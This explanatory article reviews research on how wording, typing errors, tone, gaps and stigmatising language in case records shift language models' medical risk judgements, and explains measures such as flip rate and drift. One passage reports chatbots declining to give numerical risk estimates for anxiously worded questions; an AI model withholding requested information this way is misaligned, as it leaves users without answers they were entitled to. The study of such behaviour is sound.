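# How wording and gaps in a case record change language models' risk judgements

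## Risk judgements from written cases and how their stability is tested

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, and it can then answer questions about documents that were not in its training data. A user can give it a nurse's note, a patient's message to a clinic, a probation file or a loan application and ask how urgent the case is, how likely harm is, or whether the application should succeed. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) lists healthcare, finance, legal services and education as fields where models increasingly play a part in such decisions.

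The case record is the text about the person. The risk judgement is the model's answer, which is a rating, category or recommendation about how likely or serious a harm is, or how urgently someone needs help. Two nurses can describe the same patient in different words, and one may leave out a measurement the other recorded. Experiments can test whether the judgement then changes and whether it should, but they make little sense without some idea of how the model reaches its judgement.

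### From a case record to a rating

Software first joins the instructions, the case record and the question into one text, the prompt, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token that could come next the model computes a number called a logit. A standard formula, which *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) sets out, turns the logits into probabilities:

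$$P(i) = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $N$ is the number of possible tokens and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

The simplest way to get a risk judgement is to ask for one and read the category or number in the reply. Researchers can also look underneath the reply, at the probabilities. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), the researchers started the model's reply for it with the words "The correct answer is" and recorded how probable the answers NEGATIVE (death) and POSITIVE (survival) were at that point. The risk score was

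$$p(\text{NEGATIVE}) = \frac{P_{\text{NEG}}}{P_{\text{NEG}} + P_{\text{POS}}}$$

and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a prediction of death. If the model puts 0.36 on NEGATIVE and 0.24 on POSITIVE, the score is 0.6. That does not mean that 60 in 100 such patients die. The score puts patients in an order, and nothing in the formula ties it to real death rates.

A third method is to run the model several times and take the share of replies that predict the bad outcome. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this with ten replies per patient, after finding that the probability method fails when the model reasons in writing before it answers. The scores of 3,228 intensive-care patients spread over a wide range without reasoning, but with reasoning one model's probability for its chosen answer never fell below 0.9998. The written reasoning often ended in a verdict (71.7% of the time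 for that model), which the answer token then repeated.

Tests that compare only a model's categorical answers can miss changes in its output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "yes" whose probability falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The model's output has changed, but the answer is still "yes". A much smaller fall, from 0.52 to 0.48, can reverse the decision.

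### Why the same text can get two answers

Sampling means picking a token at random according to its probability. Suppose that only two answers are possible, "urgent" with a logit of 2 and "routine" with a logit of 1. The model answers "urgent" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. This share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0, and software handles temperature 0 by always taking the most probable token.

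Even then, identical requests can get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the way servers process many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round, the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the lab got 80 different replies from 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0, and 1,000 identical replies after making the arithmetic independent of batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how, in models that reason at length, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. The effect is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and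 significant between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), so borderline cases should be affected most.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured run-to-run variation in judgements about patients by running a clinical model ten times on each of sixteen invented cases, with the text unchanged. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no criteria to follow. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither model size nor vendor explained the ranking. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way all ten times, so all the variation came from the other 21.

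Setting the temperature to 0 removed the variation in three of four models that the team ran on its own computer. A model on a commercial server still varied in 2.3% of pairs. Temperature 0 is also not always the right setting for a test. If a new wording moves the probability of "urgent" from 0.52 to 0.48, a system that samples will answer differently only slightly more often, while a system at temperature 0 will reverse its decision every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise testing at the setting the working system uses. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

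### Surface variation, framing and missing information

Surface variation is a change in spelling, spacing, tone or format that leaves the stated facts unchanged. *GAPS* (2025), a test of medical models, includes such changes, for example "NSTEMI" for "non–ST-elevation MI", two names for one type of heart attack. It also counts "kidneys not great" as a variant of a reduced kidney-function result. This case is more borderline, because the informal wording tells the reader less about how the kidneys were tested.

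Framing is the choice of words, emphasis or story used to present a set of facts. "The patient reports pain of 8 out of 10" and "the patient insists that the pain is 8 out of 10" give the same number, but "insists" invites doubt. If the facts are unchanged, neither framing nor surface variation is a good reason for a model to change its judgement.

Documentation completeness is how much of the information relevant to the judgement the case record contains. When a record is less complete, a model may reasonably change its judgement or keep it with less confidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered a model's stated confidence by about 4.8 points, while conflicting information, which should also prompt caution, had no detectable effect. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tests whether a model chooses "insufficient information"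 when that option is offered and the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is removed. A gap can also be evidence in its own right (informative missingness), as when a doctor orders no test because the patient looks well.

It is hard to tell whether an edit leaves a case "truly unchanged", and the size of the edit is no guide. Deleting the word "no" from "no chest pain" changes the case, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that the answer depends on what the model has to judge. Tone is irrelevant to whether a loan applicant meets an income threshold, but it is part of the evidence in a message from someone who may be suicidal.

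Researchers use filters to exclude rewordings that change a case's clinical meaning. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) kept only cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) combines an automatic check of meaning with a second model's verdict and a clinician's audit. The physicians' vote seems the better safeguard because it tests whether the rewording would change a competent decision, though wording can sway physicians too. Yang and colleagues concede that no rewording of a clinical case is guaranteed to keep its meaning.

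### The paired test and its controls

Nearly all the evidence comes from paired tests, in which the experimenter gives a model two versions of a case that differ in one respect and compares the answers. The case is often a vignette, a short description written or adapted for the experiment.

In practice, an edit meant to change one detail of a case also changes its wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they merely paraphrased a sentence, 14.1% of the answers changed, a difference well within chance. The result is therefore not good evidence of gender bias, because the model's sensitivity to altered text could explain it.

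Tests of stability therefore need to control for both the length of the text and the size of the edit. A sympathetic story makes a case record longer, so in their experiment on hardship stories, Chun and Elkins compared each story with a neutral passage within 10% of its length. The size of the edit matters because larger edits can change more answers. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient cases, a small model changed its answer about home care in 6% of the cases. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed its answer in 14%.

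Another control is to run the same text repeatedly, which shows how often answers change when the input stays the same. This is an easier test to pass than comparison with a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues made 24 comparisons involving changes of gender or style, and 14 of them exceeded the run-to-run variation. Only 2 of those 14 also stood out against paraphrases. Paraphrases are the better control for testing whether a model reacts to gender, because they account for its general sensitivity to wording. When that sensitivity is itself being studied, repeated runs are the fairer comparison.

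A model that never changes its answer would pass every test of stability. For the last control, called a positive control, the experimenter therefore changes a relevant fact in the case and checks that the judgement changes accordingly. In Chun and Elkins's experiment, it did 82.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues used a cruder check, in which they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. Their two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases.

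### Decision drift and flip rate

Chun and Elkins define decision drift as the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = \hat{p}_A - \hat{p}_N$$

Here $\hat{p}_A$ is the share of cases that get a certain decision, say "urgent", in the version under test, and $\hat{p}_N$ is the share in the neutral version. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the decision differs:

$$FR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[y_i^A \neq y_i^N\right]$$

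The symbol $y_i$ stands for the decision in case $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they agree.

In an invented experiment with 100 pairs, the new wording moves 6 cases from "routine" to "urgent" and 6 from "urgent" to "routine". Drift is (6 − 6)/100 = 0, while the flip rate is (6 + 6)/100 = 12%. Six patients have lost their urgent rating, but a hospital manager who looks only at drift may conclude that wording is harmless because the total number of urgent patients is unchanged.

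Some of the 12 flips would have happened without the change in wording. If the judgement flips 5% of the time when the text is identical, with either wording, about 5 of the 12 flips would be expected anyway, leaving an excess of 7 per 100. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the excess, since a true rate of 5% would produce 12 or more flips in 100 pairs only about 4 times in 1,000. But with only 100 pairs, the true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 20%. Identifying the 7 patients would require running each case many times.

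The excess is also not the size of the effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision on one case,

$$\text{expected flip rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_1 + f_2) + \delta^2$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the flip rates for repeated runs of each version and $\delta$ is the change in the probability of a "yes". The square has awkward consequences. A wording that makes "urgent" 10 percentage points less likely adds only 1 point to the flip rate, which would vanish in the noise. A flip rate no higher than that of identical text is therefore no proof that wording has no effect. In the invented experiment, an average $\delta^2$ of 0.07 means that the wording moved the probability of "urgent" by somewhere between 7 and 12 points in the average case, some up and some down. (The average shift cannot be smaller than the average of its square, or larger than the flip rate itself.)

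Testers also need to run both versions of a case several times. If a model has a 60% chance of answering "urgent" with the old wording and a 90% chance with the new, its answers to the two versions will differ 42% of the time. Two runs of the old wording will differ 48% of the time, so a tester who repeated only the old wording would see fewer flips between versions than expected and miss a shift of 30 percentage points.

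Drift does not have this weakness when the effect runs in one direction, because it then grows in step with the effect. Direction is usually checked with McNemar's test, which tests whether the flips are split more unevenly between the two directions than chance would explain. A split of six against six gives no sign of a direction. A split of eleven against one has the same 12% flip rate but a drift of 10 points, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 6 times in 1,000.

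Flip rates are hard to compare across experiments that use different scales, because a judgement can change in more ways on a finer scale. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that on one task, reducing a five-point scale to two categories removed 58.6% of the effect of rewording.

### When an effect of wording is disproportionate

An effect of a few points may be trivial or serious depending on how strongly the model responds to things that should matter. The positive control supplies the yardstick. Divide the shift caused by wording by the shift that a relevant fact causes in the same cases, with the same model and scale:

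$$\rho = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{wording}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{fact}}|}$$

If a dismissive tone lowers the share of patients rated urgent from 40% to 34%, and a fall in blood oxygen from 96% to 89% raises it from 40% to 70%, the ratio of the two changes is 6/30, or 0.2. If the fall in oxygen raises the share only to 45%, the ratio is 6/5, or 1.2, and the tone changes the share more than the fall in oxygen does. An effect of wording is disproportionate when this ratio is at least 1. Effects with lower ratios can still do harm, so it is better to report the ratio than only whether the effect is disproportionate. Where flips cancel out, drift is the wrong measure, and both parts of the ratio should instead use the flips in excess of run-to-run variation.

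A low ratio of wording-driven to substance-driven verdict changes does not show that a model judges well. Chen and colleagues had seven models judge whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At a comparable level of stability, the verdicts stayed the same in 94.5% of cases where an edit left the substance unchanged, but changed in only 31.9% of cases where human annotators had found a difference in substance. Wording edits changed the verdicts about a sixth as often as substantive ones did, but the models still missed about two thirds of the substantive changes.

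The result also depends heavily on which fact the wording is compared with. Any effect of wording looks small next to the effect of a cardiac arrest. A fairer choice is a fact that written guidelines treat as just enough to move a case up one category, and the experimenter should name it before running the test.

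## Typos, tone and spacing in patients' messages

People who write to a clinic make typing errors, leave out capitals, hedge and exclaim. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether such habits change the advice that language models give. They altered patients' messages in nine ways and compared the models' advice on each version with their advice on the original.

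### The nine alterations

A simple program made five of the alterations. It put the text in capitals or lower case, turned full stops into exclamation marks, changed or inserted letters at 3% of positions, or inserted spaces and line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, made the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, added hedges such as "maybe" and "sort of" (the uncertain version), or added words such as "wow" and "really" (the colourful version).

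The alterations represent groups of patients. The gender changes stand for women and people who use gender-neutral pronouns, uncertain language for people with health anxiety, and colourful language for people with a dramatic way of speaking. Typing errors and stray spaces imitate the writing of people with limited English or little computer experience, as well as errors introduced by the software that passes messages on.

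The messages came from two collections. OncQA contains summaries of invented cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and the team kept 61 cases in which gender was medically irrelevant. It also kept 147 posts from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum for health questions. Four models replied in free text: GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Llama-3-8B then extracted three yes-or-no answers from every reply: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they should get a resource such as a test or a referral.

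The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both collections. The first three columns of figures show how much more often the advice changed when the message was altered than when a model answered the original message again. The last two columns cover only the advice on home management. They show how much more often it changed towards less care, and how much more often it did so wrongly, judged by clinicians' answers.

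| Alteration | Home: any change | Visit: any change | Resource: any change | Home: less care | Home: less care, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
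| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Every alteration affected the advice on home management, even a change to capitals. Run-to-run variation does not explain this, because the team ran each message three times at temperature 0.7 and subtracted the rate at which advice on the original changed between runs. The low figures are less informative, because comparing only with reruns of the original can hide a shift. The 0.3 for extra spaces therefore does not prove that they had no effect on advice about resources.

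The results of a further experiment at temperature 0 are hard to use because the paper's text and table conflict. According to the text, 24% of recommendations changed, against an assumed baseline of zero. But the table also lists 24% for the unaltered messages, and only 25.5% for home-management recommendations when the messages used colourful language.

### Which way the advice moved

The changes on home management went in both directions. If the flip rate and the rate of changes towards less care are both shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions suggest, subtracting the second from the first gives the rate of changes towards more care. Colourful language had the highest flip rate in the table, but it added 6.5 percentage points of changes towards less care and 6.4 towards more, so the net change was close to zero. Typing errors added 1.0 point towards less care and 6.0 towards more,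 while lower case added 5.2 towards less and 0.8 towards more.

Advice to see a clinician shifted more consistently in one direction. With extra spaces, changes towards less care rose by 4.0 points compared with reruns, while changes of any kind rose by only 0.9. Changes towards more care must therefore have fallen by about 3 points, and the share of patients advised to see a clinician by about 7. The same calculation gives a fall in that share for all nine alterations, although for typing errors it is less than 1 point. Gourabathina and colleagues describe their results as general brittleness rather than effects with a dependable direction, which fits the results for home management better than those for visits.

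The advice on visits also changed more for women than for men under most alterations, and women more often wrongly lost a recommendation to see a clinician. Messages with extra spaces produced about 7% more errors for women. Advice on home management changed more often for men, but women were more often wrongly advised to stay at home.

This comparison is between women and men with different illnesses, and borderline cases change more easily than clear ones. The gender swap, by contrast, is a paired test. It changed the advice on home management in 7.8 percentage points more cases, hardly more than typing errors did. A general sensitivity to altered text could account for most of that, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. After removing gender markers, the team also found gaps between the patients a model classified as women and those it classified as men, although no model classified gender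 correctly more than 60% of the time.

In a separate test, the team measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 exam-style cases. They left out the uncertain and colourful versions because clinicians had written the cases. Each alteration lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The average loss was nearly the same when the model read the written case (7.5 points) as when it questioned a simulated patient over several turns (7.6 points), although the paper describes the problem as worse in conversation.

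### What the rewriting changed

These results show sensitivity to surface variation only if the alterations didn't change the facts. Capitals, exclamation marks and typing errors don't change them, though the typing errors look artificial. The program produced errors such as "feWw days" and "somekthing", which few people would type.

The versions that Llama-3-8B wrote are weaker evidence because the rewriting can change a message's meaning. In one example, a cancer patient's "I've developed a rash" became "I think I've developed a rash", which turns a report into a guess, and a cautious clinician might respond to that difference. The colourful versions of the OncQA cases were also about 15% longer than the originals, and the experiment had no neutral addition of equal length for comparison. The researchers inspected the rewrites by hand, but no panel of clinicians judged whether both versions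 deserved the same advice. The two largest figures for home management, 12.9 and 9.8, come from these model-written versions. The range of 5.4 to 7.0 points for the five mechanical alterations is safer evidence on surface variation.

The labelling adds some uncertainty. The team asked the model whether the information was sufficient and invited it to request more if it was not. A reply made up mostly of such requests has no clear answer to any of the three questions, but Llama-3-8B still had to assign one. The team also checked these labels by hand.

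### Human readers beside models

The models' instability would look less peculiar if people's advice also changed with a message's tone. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 American medical students with four models, again of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation. The researchers turned 200 cases into 800 texts by changing gender, style or format. Three students read each text, and each model responded to it three times. Students and models answered the three questions directly with yes or no.

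The paper concludes that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. It bases this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original predicts the answer to the altered version. Mutual information is a poor choice here because the models almost never recommended home management and almost always recommended a test or other resource. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 2% of cases and never changes an answer. Its mutual information is 0.14 bits, the maximum possible with so few yeses. A student who answers "yes" in 40% of cases and changes one answer in five, equally in both directions, scores 0.26 bits and so looks more stable than the model.

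The students agreed only weakly with one another: Fleiss' kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. No student saw two versions of the same case, so any comparison of their answers between versions also reflects differences between students.

The students reacted more strongly than the models to a change of format. Gourabathina and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 play doctor and patient, and GPT-4 then summarised the conversation. When the students read these summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended home management over 30% more often and resources about 20% less often. They also agreed with one another less. The models' average recommendations hardly changed. Disagreement between students can inflate the number of changed answers, but it would not by itself shift the averages in one direction.

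The summaries may have left out details from the original cases, because the simulated patient answered only the questions that the simulated doctor asked. Missing details could justify different advice, so this result does not show that the models read the summaries better. The researchers consider this explanation alongside the possibility that models are better than people at interpreting text that models wrote. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the facts in each pair.

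In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the same research group replaced the students with ten physicians who had an average of 12 years' experience. On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, average accuracy across four changes of gender and tone fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed, but the selection of cases makes this likely.

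This is stronger evidence than MedPerturb that models react to wording when competent readers do not. The effect also runs in the opposite direction to the 2025 result. Most of these models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altered wording often made them do so even more. A clinic that used them would mainly face needless appointments, though some models also failed to recommend care that patients needed.

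### Newer models and tone

All of these models are now old. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, tested current ones on 400 outpatient and emergency cases from a Shanghai hospital. Each case was written in six styles: neutral, very polite, anxious, dialect, the plain speech of someone with little education, and the precise language of someone with medical knowledge. To keep the content constant, every version of a case had to include the same list of facts, such as when the symptoms began and which symptoms were absent. Eight models diagnosed each version three times, in Chinese and in English.

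The five strongest models' accuracy differed by less than 3 points between the best and worst styles. GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from 97.9% to 99.1% in Chinese, Claude Fable 5.2 from 97.5% to 98.2% and Gemini 4 Carbon from 96.7% to 97.8%. Even at temperature 0, these three models gave the same leading diagnosis in all three runs for 92% to 95% of texts, so their answers sometimes varied when the text was unchanged.

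The result is convincing for complete records of common illnesses with typical symptoms. Models that are right 98% of the time have few borderline cases where wording could change the answer. The test included no typing errors and did not score urgency. The prompt asked for warning signs that call for urgent care, but Xia compared the replies as a whole by how much their words overlapped. A change from "see a doctor today" to "see a doctor next week" would barely affect that measure.

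The study also shows how a scoring method can produce a false alarm. Plain speech seemed to cause a loss of 6.85 points when Xia counted how many standard medical terms from the list of facts appeared in the replies. But the models had only repeated the patient's words, for example "a heavy pressure in the chest" instead of "retrosternal crushing pain".

Xia suggests that style matters mainly in conversation, where it can affect which questions a model asks next. This does not explain the 2025 results, because the models in the triage test read each message once. Dialogue also doesn't seem harmful in itself. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models each diagnosed about as accurately in ordinary dialogue as from a written case, with differences of at most 6 points. Accuracy dropped markedly only when the simulated patients voiced biased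 beliefs about their illness. Stronger models and easier cases are at least as plausible an explanation for Xia's stable results.

Smaller models still have trouble with cases told in a patient's voice. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient under financial strain, and that of a patient who drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models were on average 9.6 points less accurate on the patients' versions than on the clinician's. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, the clinician's version had "no hallucinations", while the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given the patient's version, eight of eleven models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

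The patients' versions differed in more than tone, as they were more than twice as long and usually added medical details. Missing facts are not the main explanation, because in the 84 cases where the financial-strain version happened to include the whole original text, accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice. Telling the model to ignore the patient's manner of speaking removed only 14% of the gap. Having the same model first rewrite the account as a clinical case halved the gap, but the rewrites sometimes contained invented details.

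How clearly patients express themselves appears to affect models' diagnoses more than emotional tone does. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) varied how simulated patients spoke in consultations and found that low education and broken language lowered diagnostic accuracy, while emotional tone had modest effects that differed between models. The loss of accuracy would then mainly affect people who write less fluently.

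Anxious wording can still affect how a model talks about risk. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots to convert terms such as "rare" or "common" into percentages. Anxious wording raised the odds that a chatbot would give no number 4.6-fold, more than the severity of the illness did (3.3-fold). Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no number for 43% of anxious questions, compared with 31% of all questions. Replies to anxious questions were also 69% longer. Jackson and colleagues ran this test in March 2025, and newer chatbots may behave differently. Xia's test does not show whether they do, because it covered diagnoses.

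### Typing errors and deleted words

Typing errors do the most damage when they fall in a word that is essential to the meaning. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested a system that looks up clinical trial results. Lower case, brand names and abbreviations changed its accuracy by −0.3 to +1.3 points, while errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. Random errors in a long message will mostly miss such terms, so an average over random errors can hide the risk from a misspelled drug name.

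In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of typing errors, sound-alike words and deleted words. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and the older medical model BlueBERT on sorting texts and answering questions about medical notes. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons. It fell by 5% or more in the other 119, but many of the alterations were severe, with error levels of up to 50%. Deleted words did the most harm, as expected, since a reader can often reconstruct a misspelled word but has to guess at a missing one.

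### Urgency in newer systems

The 2025 experiments were about judging how much care a patient needs, and newer systems seem less reliable at this than at diagnosis. Their advice varies even when the wording stays the same. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) put the same health questions repeatedly to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. On average, two replies to the same question shared only 70% to 74% of the levels of care that either one named.

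A study in *Nature Medicine* examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service launched in January 2026 (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the service under-triaged 52% of emergencies across 960 replies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Race and gender had no significant effect.

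Playing down the symptoms had a large effect. It multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent care by 11.7, which would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* describes these as borderline cases in which friends thought the symptoms were nothing to worry about. The message therefore gains someone's opinion as well as a different tone. But a friend's reassurance is weak evidence about an illness, so a shift of this size is hard to justify.

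Instructions outside the case record can also affect a model's risk judgements. Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, gave GPT-5.2 Instant 24 urgent cases and told it to address either the patient, a general physician or an orthopaedic surgeon. It under-triaged 10 cases when addressing the patient, 6 for the physician and 3 for the surgeon. The numbers are small, and the team ran each combination only once, so chance may account for part of the difference. The study also included a positive control with 20 pairs of cases, where the two cases in each pair differed in one medically relevant fact. In 6 pairs, the advice did not change as it should have.

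## Stigmatising language in clinical notes

Clinicians write most of a hospital record, and some of their wording is stigmatising, meaning that it casts doubt on, blames or belittles the patient. A doctor may write that a patient "claims" to be in pain or "refused" a treatment, and the next doctor may read this before meeting the patient.

An experiment published in 2018 tested whether such wording affects the next reader. At a large American teaching hospital, 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) each read one of two notes about the same invented man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. One note was neutral, and the other used stigmatising phrases from the hospital's real records. Residents who read the stigmatising note chose less intensive pain treatment, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with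 5.3 for those who read the neutral note. Students and residents together also had a worse attitude to the patient after reading the stigmatising note, averaging 20.3 compared with 25.1 on a scale from 7 to 35. When asked which features of the note conveyed an attitude, many participants could identify the loaded phrases, although these had probably influenced their own answers.

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of this experiment on language models. Two members of the Johns Hopkins University group had also worked on the 2018 experiment, and the new one reuses much of the old sickle cell note.

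### Four patients and nine models

Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about four patients: one with sickle cell disease, one with obesity and a painful knee, one with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), and one with fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm). For each note, the team prepared 21 stigmatising replacements. Seven questioned whether the patient was telling the truth (doubt), seven attributed missed treatment to personal failings (blame), and seven portrayed the patient as unpleasant or disreputable (maligning).

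The team inserted 1, 4 or 7 replacements of a single kind, or 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 drawn from all three kinds. With the neutral note, that makes 15 versions for each patient. The team then made 128 variants of every version by changing the patient's name, age, gender and race. The sickle cell patients were all Black, so the team varied their sexual orientation instead of race. Each model therefore read 1,920 texts per condition.

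The models had to choose one of four treatments. For the painful knee, they could continue the current plan (0 points), order an MRI scan (50), refer the patient to a surgeon (50), or do both (100). The other conditions had similar scales. A fall of 10 points in the average could mean that 20 patients in 100 lost either the scan or the referral, or that 10 in 100 lost both. The models also filled in a ten-item questionnaire about their attitude to the patient, a fuller version of the one from 2018.

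The nine models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 and five Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5). They came out between April 2025 and March 2026, so they are older than the best models in Xia's test of patients' manner of speaking. All ran at temperature 0. The team switched off written reasoning where it could and set it to the minimum in the three models that always reason (Gemini, Claude and MiniMax).

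### Less treatment and worse attitudes

All nine models tended to recommend less treatment after reading stigmatising notes, although some models' decisions stayed fairly stable for some conditions. A single stigmatising phrase caused a statistically significant change, and the effect grew with the number of phrases. Phrases that expressed doubt lowered the treatment scores most, while those that blamed or maligned the patient lowered them somewhat less.

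The models reduced treatment most for the fibromyalgia patient, followed by the patients with obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia gives a model few objective findings to rely on once the note has cast doubt on the patient. This is plausible, but each condition had only one patient and its own treatment scale, so the ranking may reflect the choice of patients and scales. Qwen's and DeepSeek's recommendations changed most and GLM's least.

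The paper's text gives the direction and significance of these shifts, and its charts show their size. Statistical significance is easy to reach here because each dose has 4,608 answers when all models and conditions are pooled, enough to make a change of about 2 percentage points in a yes-or-no decision significant. The 128 variants are also near copies of one note, so the large number of answers cannot make up for having only four patients.

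The consistent direction of the shift is better evidence. The experiment had no neutral paraphrases for comparison, but the general sensitivity to altered text that Yang and colleagues measured would probably move decisions in both directions, so it is unlikely to explain a shift towards less treatment that appeared in nine models and grew with the dose of stigmatising language. The experiment also had no positive control, so there is nothing to compare the size of the effect against.

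The single-phrase result matters more in practice if such phrases are common. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found well-documented stigmatising terms about diabetes, substance use or chronic pain in 2.5% of hospital admission notes. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a recent large study that put the share between 42.8% and 59.1%, depending on the type of note. The share evidently depends heavily on how stigmatising language is defined. By either estimate, a note with one or two such phrases is a more realistic test than one with 21.

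The attitude scores fell in every model and for every condition, most sharply for the sickle cell patient, whose treatment had changed least. Gemini's scores fell most and Claude's least. Blame had the largest effect on attitude scores and doubt the smallest, although doubt had the largest effect on treatment scores. Huang and colleagues conclude that stigmatising language damages a model's internal representation of the patient even when the recommended treatment stays fair.

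The questionnaire cannot show that, because it measures the model's answers and not what happens inside it. Several items also ask for predictions about behaviour that the stigmatising notes describe, such as how likely the patient is to ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or exaggerate discomfort. Anyone who has just read that a patient is "poorly compliant" should rate further non-compliance as more likely. Part of the fall is therefore ordinary reading comprehension, which would also explain why blame affected these scores most. Three other items ask how much the respondent likes, respects and feels for the patient. The 2018 researchers did not give their participants these items in that form because they thought them unsuitable for an invented patient, and it is even less clear what a language model's answers to them mean.

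The paper also describes the models as exacerbating human bias. But no clinicians read the four new pairs of notes, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have reacted less strongly than the models.

### Wording compared with demographics

Stigmatising language affected both treatment and attitude far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation did. Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that the main source of unfairness in medical models is shifting from open prejudice to loaded wording.

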